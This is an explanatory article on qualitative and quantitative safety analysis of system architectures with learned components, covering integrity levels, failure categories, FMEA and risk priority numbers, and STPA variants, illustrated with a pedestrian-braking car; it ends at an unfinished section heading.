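# Analysing the architecture of AI systems for safety: qualitative and quantitative methods

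## What is analysed, and what counts as safe enough?

Architectural safety analysis is a branch of safety engineering in which engineers examine a design to find out how it could hurt someone, and how often. They look at the parts, the connections between them, how each part can fail, and what in the design would catch a failure before it does harm. Engineers have long analysed aircraft, nuclear plants and cars this way. Some designs now include a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

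The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how engineers build safety-critical systems and where learned components disrupt that process. It calls an engineered system "safety-critical" if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment.

The example here is a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. A camera sends images to a computer, where a neural network marks each person and a planning program determines whether to brake. A radar covers the same stretch of road. A monitor compares the two sensors' results and, when the network's output looks untrustworthy, switches to a fallback, a simpler program that slows the car for any obstacle on the radar.

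### Three levels of architecture

"Architecture" has three meanings in this field, and a finding about one of them may tell an engineer very little about the others.

In its widest sense, "architecture" covers the system around the model, including the sensors, processing, monitor, fallback and brakes. Real systems have more parts than the example. In the driverless-car architecture that the National Academies committee presents as typical, the perception part alone contains eight computer vision components. Their outputs go to modules that merge the sensor data and locate the car on a map, then to planning, then to control. Engineers can train many of these modules or program them conventionally. The main question at this level is what the car does when a network's output is wrong.

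The analysis also covers the hardware that runs the network. The same trained network can run on a desktop graphics card or on an automotive chip with protected memory. Its outputs will be much the same on either as long as the hardware works correctly, but its exposure to physical faults will differ.

The network consists of blocks of layers. Some blocks turn pixels into intermediate numbers, and others turn those numbers into boxes around people. A designer chooses the size and order of the blocks, but training determines what the numbers passed between them represent. A block is therefore a much less convenient unit of analysis than a subroutine with a written purpose.

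*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) similarly divides products into the AI system, the "AI item" (the component that holds the model and its parameters) and the execution platform. The blocks of the network are within the AI item.

### From a hazard to a target

The analysis starts with harm and works back to the machine. In the industrial standard IEC 61508, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The obvious hazard for the braking car is that it does not brake for a person in the road. A less obvious one is that it brakes hard for no reason and the lorry behind runs into it. A design change that reduces the risk from one hazard can increase the risk from the other.

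Engineers then grade the severity of each hazard and decide how much risk is tolerable. This is partly a social judgement, and the National Academies committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to take part. The tolerable level depends on context. For example, people tolerate a different risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. The level is never zero, because every system carries some risk. The result is a safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of the dangerous event.

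An integrity level expresses the objective as a grade of required rigour. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, while cars use ASIL A to D and aircraft use DAL E to A. Pilz's *IEC 62061– Safety integrity level (SIL)* gives an example for industrial machinery. Before designing the safeguard, engineers score the hazard 3 for severity, 4 for how often people are exposed, 5 for how probable the hazardous event is and 5 for how hard it is to avoid. The last three scores add up to 14, and a table gives SIL 3 for a severity of 3 and a total of 14.

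For functions that work continuously or often, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, and the right-hand column is calculated from them at 8,760 hours a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |
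| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The long times make sense because many copies of a product are in use at once. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour means roughly one dangerous failure every three years across the fleet. For a function that rarely acts, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers count failures per demand instead, and SIL 3 then means between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 10,000.

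Once the target is set, the engineers draft a design and divide the target among its parts. Where every part of a chain has to work, the parts' hourly rates of dangerous failure add up, and the sum must stay under the limit for the level, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. Suppose the camera contributes 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the computer 4 × 10⁻⁸ and the brake controller 2 × 10⁻⁸ (invented figures). The total is 9 × 10⁻⁸, just under the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷.

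Engineers then analyse the draft and usually redesign it. Under IEC 61508, they assess and reduce risk repeatedly until the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes how IEC 61508 also ranks the remedies: an inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user. For the braking car, these could be a lower top speed near schools, a radar-triggered brake and a page in the handbook.

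### Three kinds of failure

An hourly failure rate suits parts that break at unpredictable times. Not all failures happen this way, so a low rate is not enough on its own to achieve an integrity level. In the machinery scheme that Pilz describes, each subsystem must also meet architectural constraints and show "systematic safety integrity", which concerns engineering mistakes.

A random hardware failure is a physical fault that occurs at an unpredictable time. For example, a bit flips in the memory that holds the weights of the pedestrian camera's network, and the network stops marking people it marked a moment earlier. Engineers can't predict when this will happen in a given car, but they can estimate how often it happens over many chips and many hours.

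A systematic fault is a flaw in specification, design, data or code that produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer writes a clean-up routine that discards any detection box touching the edge of the image. Every car of that model will then fail to detect pedestrians stepping in from the side for the first few frames. Spare hardware does not help, because each spare runs the same routine.

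A performance insufficiency is a wrong output from a component that works as built but does not generalise to the input. For example, a network may fail to detect someone in a long rain cape pushing a wheelbarrow across the road at dusk, even though the chip works and the code matches its specification. The National Academies committee lists several causes of such errors. The training data may have gaps, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A network may also have learned a misleading cue. One network that sorted bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

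The wheelbarrow error clearly does not fit the older category of random hardware failure, because nothing has broken. With a new chip, the network would still miss the same person in the same image. How often the error occurs depends on how often such people cross the road at dusk, not on the age of the electronics, so an hour's driving in one town may carry far more risk than an hour in another.

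There is a stronger case for calling it a systematic fault, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the documentation or something similar. Read literally, this definition covers the wheelbarrow case if retraining counts as a design change.

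The usual methods for preventing systematic faults are hard to apply to learned components. Engineers prevent these faults by writing a specification and checking each stage of the work against it. For a learned component, training examples take the place of the written specification, as the National Academies committee observes, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A reviewer cannot point to a wrong line, and nobody can list all the triggering conditions, since the cape, the barrow and the dusk may each be harmless except in combination.

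Standards bodies handle this differently. ISO/IEC keeps the two old categories and extends its catalogue of measures against systematic failures to suit AI. The car industry created a separate category. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning shortcomings in specification or performance, and leaves out faults that the industry's older standard, ISO 26262, covers. A German standard, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, goes further and, according to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues, treats AI as a third type of technology alongside electronics and software.

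The separate category seems more useful for analysing a design, because the remedies differ. Protected memory deals with bit flips and code review finds the clean-up routine, but neither protects the person with the wheelbarrow. Adding radar or switching the function off at dusk might. The border between the categories is not perfectly sharp, though. If the system misses wheelchair users because annotators forgot to mark them in a batch of training images, the misses count as a systematic fault, since someone can find and correct the flaw in the data. If wheelchair users were scarce in the data, the same misses count as a performance insufficiency.

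Projects often divide the work along these lines. In its traffic-sign recognition example, the British standards body BSI addressed the functional insufficiencies of the learned component and assumed that other work would cover random hardware failures and systematic faults in the execution platform. This division is reasonable provided that someone combines the analyses, because all three problems can endanger pedestrians.

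### What the two kinds of analysis deliver

A qualitative analysis describes how a design can fail. It identifies which failures can cause the dangerous event alone and which can cause it only in combination with others. Suppose the engineers of the braking car go through their drawing part by part. If the camera network misses a person, that alone doesn't cause a collision as long as the radar detects them. A failed brake controller is enough on its own, and so is a failed power supply, because the camera and radar share one. The engineers can learn this before they know any part's failure rate, while the drawing is still easy to change.

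The drawing doesn't show how likely each failure is. The brake controller and the power supply look equally bad on it because either can cause the event alone. A quantitative analysis adds failure rates. Suppose the controller fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, as before, and the supply at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The controller then uses up a fifth of the SIL 3 ceiling, while the supply's rate is twice the ceiling, so the money should go towards a second supply.

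Quantitative analysis also has a weakness, and a more dangerous one. It covers only the failures that someone has put into the calculation. If the engineers had drawn two separate power supplies where the car has one, they would have treated the loss of the camera and the loss of the radar as independent failures. Multiplying the two small probabilities would then have made losing both seem much less likely than it is. Engineers therefore use both kinds of analysis, normally starting with the qualitative one.

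A learned component's error, such as "network misses a pedestrian", fits easily into a qualitative list of failures but has no obvious entry in a quantitative one. The camera's failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour covers broken electronics, not pedestrians missed when the camera and network are both running normally.

### Current practice

The National Academies committee calls a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whereas the most critical subsystems have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

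The two figures have different units, so comparing them cannot measure the gap. The error rate is per image, while the failure targets are per hour or per demand. At 30 images a second, a camera takes 108,000 images an hour, and a 5 percent error rate would mean errors in 5,400 of them. Most of those errors would do no harm, because the system gets the next image right or the object is a bush beside the road. To convert one figure to the other, an engineer would need to know how many misses in a row are dangerous and how strongly misses cluster. Still, the change of units is unlikely to account for a difference of nearly eight orders of magnitude, so the committee's conclusion probably stands.

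Average accuracy can also hide the worst cases. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, told a webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). A detector that finds 97 percent of pedestrians might miss 3 percent of every group, or it might miss nearly everyone in a wheelchair.

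The National Academies committee therefore emphasises the rest of the architecture. It keeps the usual tools, which include hazard analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (a table of how each part can fail and with what result), redundancy, testing and monitoring during operation. It would also add parts that compensate for the network's weaknesses. Each learned component should report how uncertain its output is, so that the car can slow down and re-examine an object it cannot identify. Each should also have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. The car also needs a detector for the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work.

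Some of these safeguards are also learned components, and they make errors too. For example, a computer-vision fog detector can miss fog. Engineers can measure its error rate on test data, but the figure holds on the road only if the test data represent the out-of-domain conditions that cars will meet. This assumption is even harder to defend for novelty detectors, because engineers have to test them on novelties they already know about. The committee found that nobody can check such assumptions before deployment.

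## How can each part of the design fail?

Engineers usually answer this question with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of part failures and their effects. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

### Filling in the table

A team from several departments starts by drawing the parts and what passes between them. They write each part's function beside it. For the network in the braking car, this could be "mark every person in the camera image".

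The team then applies guidewords, a short list of standard ways in which a function can go wrong. *FMEA* (1997), a quick-reference guide, lists full, partial and intermittent loss of the function, and excess of it. For software, analysts often ask instead whether a value is missing, incorrect, too high or late. Such lists suit a learned component fairly well, because analysts can ask how its function could fail without understanding how it works inside. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* makes a similar point about the list in the FMEA handbook that the American and German car-industry bodies AIAG and VDA published in 2019. Engineers can use that list early in a project because it concerns functions rather than structure.

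Each guideword that makes sense for a part gives a failure mode. The team traces its effects upwards and its causes downwards, then lists the safeguards that already exist. Three lines for the pedestrian network might look like this (an invented example):

| Guideword | Failure mode | Effect | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | No box around a person | The car does not brake | Few similar people in the training data | Radar and monitor |
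| Incorrect value | Box around a shadow | The car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind | The network learned a misleading cue | Planner waits for several frames that agree |
| Late value | Box arrives half a second late | The car brakes about 7 metres too late at 50 km/h | Overloaded computer | Timer that triggers the fallback |

Waiting for several frames also delays braking for a real person. This conflict is easy to overlook in a design meeting, and a good part of the method's value is that the table makes it clear.

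Barsalou points out that whether something counts as a cause or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. For example, "no box around a person" is a failure mode of the network, but it would be a cause in a table for the whole car and an effect in a table for the training data.

A long FMEA can have hundreds of lines, so the team scores each one from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A higher detection score means the failure is harder to notice, and a 10 means it is practically impossible to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number (RPN) from 1 to 1,000. The team works on the lines with the highest RPNs first, then rescores them. Severity seldom changes, because better prevention or detection doesn't make a collision less harmful. Lowering it usually takes a different design concept.

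### An end-to-end driving model

The braking car has separate parts with separate jobs. An end-to-end model is one trained network that maps sensor data to plans or commands without separately specified modules, so it is not obvious what to list in the parts column. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA to text-to-image generators and reported that it was "challenging to break down the model architecture into specific components".

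In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia (2025) applied this method to a driving model. They assembled a reference design from two published systems, GAIA-2 and GenAD, which predict how a driving scene will develop. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent representation, the numbers the network uses internally to represent its input. A latent denoiser starts from a noisy version of these numbers and refines it step by step into a prediction of the scene, using features extracted by a U-Net, a type of image-processing network. A decoder can turn the prediction back into video, and a small planner uses the features to produce a short series of waypoints for the car.

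The blocks became the parts of the FMEA. This requires access to the architecture, which Pitale and colleagues state as a precondition, so a carmaker that buys a closed model from a supplier could not start the analysis.

They then matched the usual guidewords to failures typical of AI. Hallucination, where the model produces something that isn't there, became an "incorrect value". Temporal misprediction, where it gets the movement of other road users wrong, became an incorrect value or incorrect timing. They also included the effects of quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with less precision so that a large model fits on a car's computer. Three of their eight lines, slightly shortened, show the result:

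| Part | Failure mode (guideword) | On the road | Cause | S × O × D = RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent denoiser, quantised activations | Hallucination (incorrect value) | Phantom pedestrians and obstacles | Limited range for the internal numbers | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 |
| Temporal attention, which relates successive moments | Temporal misprediction (incorrect value or timing) | Misjudged motion of other road users in bad weather | Traffic unlike the training data, such as in a heavy snowstorm | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 |
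| U-Net, quantised weights | Degraded features (incorrect or missing value) | Road edges missed in unusual light | Less capacity across the network's layers | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 |

The mapping helps safety engineers who have never trained a network understand an unfamiliar technology, but it is less useful for diagnosing failures. "Incorrect value" implies that a correct value exists, and no designer has specified what numbers the denoiser should output. Pitale and colleagues therefore describe the failure by what happens on the road. But a phantom pedestrian could originate in the encoder, the denoiser or the interaction between them, and engineers can't tell which from the table. Pitale and colleagues say that such networks lack clear causal chains.

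Pitale and colleagues state that the scores are expert judgement, and they give reasons for the highest ones. Occurrence is 7 for the quantised denoiser because the model often receives inputs unlike its training data, and detection is 4 because the phantom objects can look plausible. These reasons are sensible, but they would fit a 6 or an 8 about as well, and no failure counts support the choice.

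VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of slides on a draft of the joint handbook, gives an occurrence score of 10 to a first application of new technology without operating experience, or to operating conditions that vary widely and unpredictably. A reviewer could argue that an end-to-end driving model qualifies for this score, which would raise the number from 252 to 360 without any change to the car.

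The judgements in an FMEA also depend on who makes them. *Beyond the ML Model* warns that analysts' experience, professional biases and incentives can affect the analysis, and mentions company cultures that favour fast launches. Automating the work does not remove the problem. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* reports that a language model's draft scores for severity, occurrence and detection were 70 to 90 percent accurate, but accuracy was measured against ratings that experts had validated.

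### Adding monitors

An FMEA examines failures one at a time and handles combinations poorly. Pitale and colleagues therefore also drew part of a fault tree, a logic diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the failures that cause it. Their tree has separate paths for errors inside the end-to-end model, such as bad latent representations and mispredicted motion, whereas a conventional tree would show the whole model as one box. Some of these errors were single points of failure, meaning that one alone was enough to make the car do something unsafe.

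The revised design adds three parts. A policy monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions. A safety evaluator checks the planned path against rules and physics, so it can reject a 90-degree turn at motorway speed. An arbitrator chooses the path with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks.

In the revised tree, the single-point failures become dual-point or multi-point failures. A phantom obstacle now causes an unsafe manoeuvre only if the checks fail to catch it. This improves the design, but how much depends on how often the checks miss the model's errors, and the tree does not show that rate.

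In the revised FMEA, Pitale and colleagues lower the detection score to 1 in all eight lines and leave severity and occurrence unchanged. This reduces the risk priority number from 252 to 63 in two lines and from 150 to 50 in the U-Net line.

This arithmetic doesn't measure how well the monitors work. With detection set to 1, the new RPN is severity times occurrence, so the RPN falls by a factor equal to the old detection score. A line with an old detection score of 4 improves fourfold and a line with a score of 2 improves twofold, however good or bad the safeguard is. Pitale and colleagues report no measurements to support any of the detection scores of 1.

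A score of 1 is also a strong claim. In the VDA QMC slides, the detection column rates tests that engineers carry out before production, and 1 is for detection that someone has already validated. Monitors that work while the customer is driving have their own supplement, FMEA-MSR (for "monitoring and system response"), with a separate monitoring score. A monitoring score of 1 means the system will always detect the failure and respond in time, in any operating condition. It's hard to see how a monitor based on uncertainty estimates could meet that requirement in a snowstorm. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), a vehicle standard for FMEA, also includes a version of the supplement.

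Some of the improvements are also in the wrong column. For the U-Net, the listed remedy is quantisation-aware training, which imitates the lower precision during training so that the network loses less accuracy. If it works, missed road edges become rarer, which should lower the occurrence score, but it does not help detect those that remain. The remedy for an outdated training set, a pipeline that keeps collecting unusual examples and updating the model, would also reduce occurrence rather than improve detection. The distinction matters because FMEA practitioners prefer prevention to detection. The 1997 quick-reference guide ranks removing causes and reducing occurrence above better detection, which it calls the "last option".

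The revised table has no rows for the monitor, the evaluator or the arbitrator, although each can now fail. The evaluator might reject a sharp swerve that would have saved a cyclist. The arbitrator might find that no path passes both checks. Pitale and colleagues do mention that the additions need computing time and could slow the car's response, which gives at least one failure mode to add to the table. They call the analysis partial, and a full one would have to repeat the process with the new parts included.

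### Multiplying the scores

Critics of the RPN argue that better evidence for the individual scores would not fix it. In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) objects to multiplying the scores at all and calls the RPN "nonsense squared". The scores are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without fixing the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as length.

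Occurrence ratings are not proportional to failure rates. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* reproduces an older AIAG scale in which 10 stands for one failure in 2 and 7 for one failure in 20. Moving from 10 to 7 therefore cuts the failure rate to a tenth but lowers the RPN by only 30 percent. For the same reason, the fall in RPN from 252 to 63 does not mean the design is four times safer.

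Very different problems can also get the same RPN, and so the same rank. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different RPNs, and Wheeler looks at the 15 combinations that give 360. One is a hazardous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching during design. Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they have no chance of catching.

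Wheeler would write the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. Sorting by this code puts the most severe failures first. In the eight original lines of HySAFE-AI, the four with severity 10 have the four lowest RPNs, from 80 to 150, so they would move ahead of the four with severity 9. Corrupted training data (10, 4, 2) would move from last place to fourth, ahead of both lines with an RPN of 252.

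This ordering also produces odd results. A reader of Wheeler's article asked whether 811 is really worse than 799. The code ranks a severe failure that almost never happens and is easy to catch above a slightly less severe one that happens constantly and escapes every test. Other readers defended the RPN as an aid to judgement, or said that arguments over scoring distract teams from describing failures and causes properly. One reader sorted failures into three severity classes and used the RPN only within each class. Wheeler objects to multiplying the scores, but accepts that doing an FMEA at the design stage, when there are no data yet, is better than doing nothing.

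The AIAG-VDA handbook replaces the product with a table, where engineers look up the three scores to find an action priority of high, medium or low. This priority ranks the need for action and does not measure risk. Severity has the most influence on it, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou compares a life-threatening failure with scores of 10, 6 and 2 to a barely noticeable one with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first gets a high priority and the second a low one. The team must act on a high priority or document why the present safeguards are enough.

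To see how far the two systems differ, Barsalou applied both to 10,000 generated combinations of scores. Of the 3,199 combinations with a high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, a common threshold for action. Another 625 combinations had a low priority despite an RPN of 100 or more. The scores were spread evenly over the scales rather than taken from real products, so the counts don't show how often a typical company would find such disagreements. Barsalou also advises against using any threshold in a real FMEA, but people still do. For example, *Assessing the risks of applying artificial intelligence to occupational safety* examines an injury to a worker whom an AI system failed to detect. It gives that failure an RPN of 270 and compares it with a threshold of 100.

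HySAFE-AI's revised scores fall into this gap. After the redesign, all eight RPNs are between 40 and 63, so a team with a threshold of 100 would take no further action. In the action priority matrix that Barsalou prints, all eight lines start as high. Even with the best detection score, 1, four of them, including the phantom pedestrians and the mispredicted motion, stay high because a severity of 9 with an occurrence of 6 or 7 is high whatever the detection score. The other four drop to medium. Under this matrix, the team still has to make the failures rarer or explain in writing why it need not.

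The table is a better rule for deciding what to work on, but it still depends on the same three scores. If the occurrence score for phantom pedestrians should have been 5 instead of 7, perfect detection would have lowered that line's priority to medium too.

### Analysing the training process

Two of HySAFE-AI's eight lines, outdated data and corrupted data, concern the training set. The training set is an odd entry in a parts list because it is not in the finished car. Manufacturers have long had a separate tool for such errors, the process FMEA, which lists the steps of making a product instead of its parts.

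Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply this tool to machine learning. Most of the team works at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and Seifert is at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Schmitt and colleagues presented the work in June 2025. They divide the making of a model into eleven steps, from requesting data through training and tuning to analysing feedback after deployment, and supply a template with failure modes, causes and remedies already filled in. One line reads:

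| Step | Guideword | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Missing | Insufficient data processing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce biases | Standardise data-cleaning procedures |

The scores are left for each team to add, and the template keeps the RPN.

An FMEA of the training process can find causes that an analysis of the system's parts would miss. In the case of the braking car that failed to detect the person with the wheelbarrow, an FMEA of the car can record that the network may miss someone and that the radar is there to help. In an FMEA of the training process, analysts ask whether anyone requested images of people pushing things at dusk, and whether the test set came from the same few streets as the training set. Schmitt and colleagues list both incomplete data requests and unrepresentative test sets as failures.

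A process FMEA is weakest at linking a step in the process to harm on the road. If someone handles missing values badly, the network might become slightly less accurate overall, or it might start to miss children. The line in the table doesn't show which, so the severity score is largely a guess. A process FMEA also doesn't cover what the car does once the network has missed someone, so a project with a learned component needs both analyses.

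The template needs checking before use. In the lines on preprocessing, the remedy for incorrectly scaled data is to automate feature engineering (constructing useful inputs from raw data), and the remedy for inadequate feature engineering is to document transformations. The two remedies would make more sense swapped. A team that uses the template as a checklist, as Schmitt and colleagues suggest among other uses, could complete both items without fixing either problem.

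### Evidence that the method works

In *Fault Tree Analysis and Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Martinez, Eguia and colleagues (2023) searched the literature for uses of the two methods on systems with AI components. They found 24 primary sources across many safety-critical applications and concluded that the proposed approaches needed more evidence from evaluations. Pitale and colleagues, summarising the same study, add that most of the published analyses dealt with application-specific faults rather than failures intrinsic to AI.

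HySAFE-AI and the ML FMEA, which came two years later, deal more directly with how learned components fail, but neither supplies the missing evidence. Pitale and colleagues did not test their monitors, and Schmitt and colleagues left a proof of concept to future work.

Such evidence is difficult to get because an FMEA predicts failures that mostly have not happened yet, a difficulty that *Beyond the ML Model* also raises. As a modest test, two teams could analyse the same driving model separately and compare their tables, and someone could later check the failures seen in road trials against both. If the trials kept producing failures that neither team had listed, no scoring system would help.

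## What can go wrong between the parts?

An FMEA starts with a part that fails. But some accidents happen while every part meets its specification, because the parts' correct behaviours combine badly. Engineers look for such combinations with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson proposed the accident model behind STPA in the early 2000s, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recount in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), and later developed the method with John Thomas. Her model treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something gives commands that keep a process within safe limits. A command that is wrong for the situation can lead to an accident even if nothing has broken.

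### A hazard with no broken part

Analysts begin with the losses, the outcomes that the people affected will not accept. For the braking car, these include injuries to someone in the road and to someone in the vehicle behind. They also draw a boundary around what the designers can influence. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb is outside it.

The next step is to identify the hazards. The STPA handbook, cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. The braking car's two hazards, missed braking and needless braking, both fit this definition. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the car must slow down for any person in its path".

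In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and parts of the system. The planner commands the brakes using a process model, an internal picture of the road that it builds from the detector's boxes and the car's speed. The monitor can overrule the planner by switching to the fallback. The driver can overrule both, and a dashboard light shows the driver whether the system is working.

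Suppose the parts in this invented example have the following specifications. The camera takes 30 frames a second, and the detector must mark a visible person in at least 80 percent of them. The planner brakes once a box has appeared in five consecutive frames, so that a shadow briefly mistaken for a person doesn't stop the car. The monitor switches to the fallback once camera and radar have disagreed for ten consecutive frames, because radar echoes are also intermittent.

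The third step is to find unsafe control actions, commands that can lead to a hazard in a particular context. Analysts check every command in the diagram for four kinds of problem. For the planner's command to brake, the result might be:

| Kind of problem | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The planner does not brake while a person is in the path |
| Given | The planner brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
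| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner brakes when the car is already too close to stop |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The planner releases the brakes while the person is still in the path |

At this stage, as Mylius explains, analysts do not yet consider causes or whether a safeguard would help.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios to explain the causes. In a scenario for the first row, a flickering street lamp spoils every fifth frame, so the detector repeatedly marks the pedestrian in four frames and misses the next. It still finds the person in 80 percent of frames, as its specification requires. The planner counts four detections and then has to restart. The monitor registers a disagreement for only one frame, so it restarts its count too. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 21 metres in a second and a half without braking, while the dashboard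 light indicates no fault.

Testing might not reveal the problem. If the detector missed one frame in five at random, the planner would brake after about ten frames on average, or a third of a second. The system would therefore look acceptable in a simulation with random misses.

The remedy is a requirement on how the parts work together. For example, the planner could be required to brake after four boxes in any five frames. This rule would let more phantom boxes through, so the analysts would have to revisit the second row of the table.

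A careful FMEA team might find the same problem. But the FMEA of the braking car lists the planner's waiting rule as a safeguard against phantom boxes and puts the missed person on a different line, and the team has no routine step for comparing the two lines. Because STPA analysts do not start from a failure mechanism, Mylius considers the method suitable for finding wrong process models and unforeseen interactions in systems that work as designed.

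### Training as part of the control structure

The detector is a single box in this diagram, so the analysis does not look inside it to explain why it misses frames. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often self-driving vehicles, and found the same limit. None of the papers divided a component any further, so a neural network was always one box. Only two covered the development process as well as the system in operation.

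DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, keeps the usual steps but enlarges the control structure. It adds developers as controllers. Their commands include the choice of training settings, and their feedback is test results. Analysts also draw the network's layers and treat the signals between them as control actions.

Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards that its developers define. The network estimates the future reward for each possible action, and the system normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA can show that the component may not send the correct braking signal. Qi and colleagues traced this failure to possible causes in both development and the network itself. During development, someone might leave a goal out of the reward function or choose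 the wrong training settings. In the network, a layer might scan its input too coarsely and lose information, or the highest estimated reward might differ from the highest actual one.

The reward function is a convincing addition. A developer who penalises collisions but forgets to penalise needless braking has given a wrong command, much as a planner does when it brakes for a shadow. The findings about layers seem weaker. Reward estimates in such a network are never exact, so engineers need to know how much error is dangerous, but the analysis sets no limit. Qi and colleagues propose remedies for this error, including more varied training data and replaying past experience during training, but these are good practice for almost any system of this type.

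Qi and colleagues compared the result with another team's STPA of an emergency brake. They rated DeepSTPA as comprehensive in finding hazards and causes, and STPA as partial. They also rated DeepSTPA high in time and cost, and STPA low. These are their own ratings, and analysing a diagram with more commands will almost inevitably find more unsafe ones.

### UniSTPA: from data collection to the road

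*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA in the same two directions for an end-to-end driving model. The model runs a motorway function that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but hands control back to the driver when it reaches its limits. The model has modules for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them. Without such interfaces, analysts would have no internal links to draw. Developers train all the modules together, which raises the separate question of whether anyone can specify what each should do.

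Kou and colleagues started from four losses, ranging from injury to damaged trust, and six hazards, such as driving outside the operational design domain. Their control structure covers five stages. They list 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of them before deployment. One from each stage, in simplified wording, shows how the analysis proceeds from an action to a requirement:

| Stage | Unsafe control action | One possible cause | Requirement |
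|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Training scenarios omit vehicles weaving across each other at motorway ramps | Developers overlook regional differences in ramp design | Scenario library covering several regions |
| Data preparation | Conflicts between sensors remain unresolved at high speed | The system gives priority to the wrong sensor | Continuous assessment of each sensor's reliability |
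| Training | The model mispredicts other drivers' lane changes | Information passes between modules too slowly | Faster sharing between modules |
| Verification | The validator misses conflicting paths in dense traffic | The test scenarios lack such traffic | Test library of critical traffic situations |
| Deployment | The driver gets no prompt to take over at the edge of the domain | Slow communication between the monitor and the driver display | Fast, monitored transmission |

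STPA is well suited to problems like the missing prompt. The monitor and the display may each work, but the delay between them may use up the time the driver needs. The information-gathering and verification rows are connected, because if the same people choose the training and test scenarios, they may leave the same traffic out of both, and the model will still pass its tests.

Other entries, such as "insufficient detection of small obstacles", look like performance insufficiencies reworded as commands. An FMEA team would find that one through the guideword "missing value". Kou and colleagues examine two training-stage actions in detail and give seven causes for them. Only one of the seven, the slow transfer in the table, concerns a link between modules. They chose these entries as examples, so their full analysis may contain more causes of this kind.

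They also propose monitors for the car's motion, its perception and its planned path, with responses that range from requesting a takeover to switching the function off. Developers would use the alarms as feedback, for example by turning a path that the monitor rejects on the road into a new test scenario.

Kou and colleagues conclude that STPA restricted to the operating phase would have missed most of the 14 actions, but this is true almost by definition, since 11 of them happen before that phase. A fairer comparison would be with an FMEA of the training process. The template from Schmitt and colleagues already covers some of the same issues, but nobody has applied both methods to this driving function.

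### FMEA and STPA side by side

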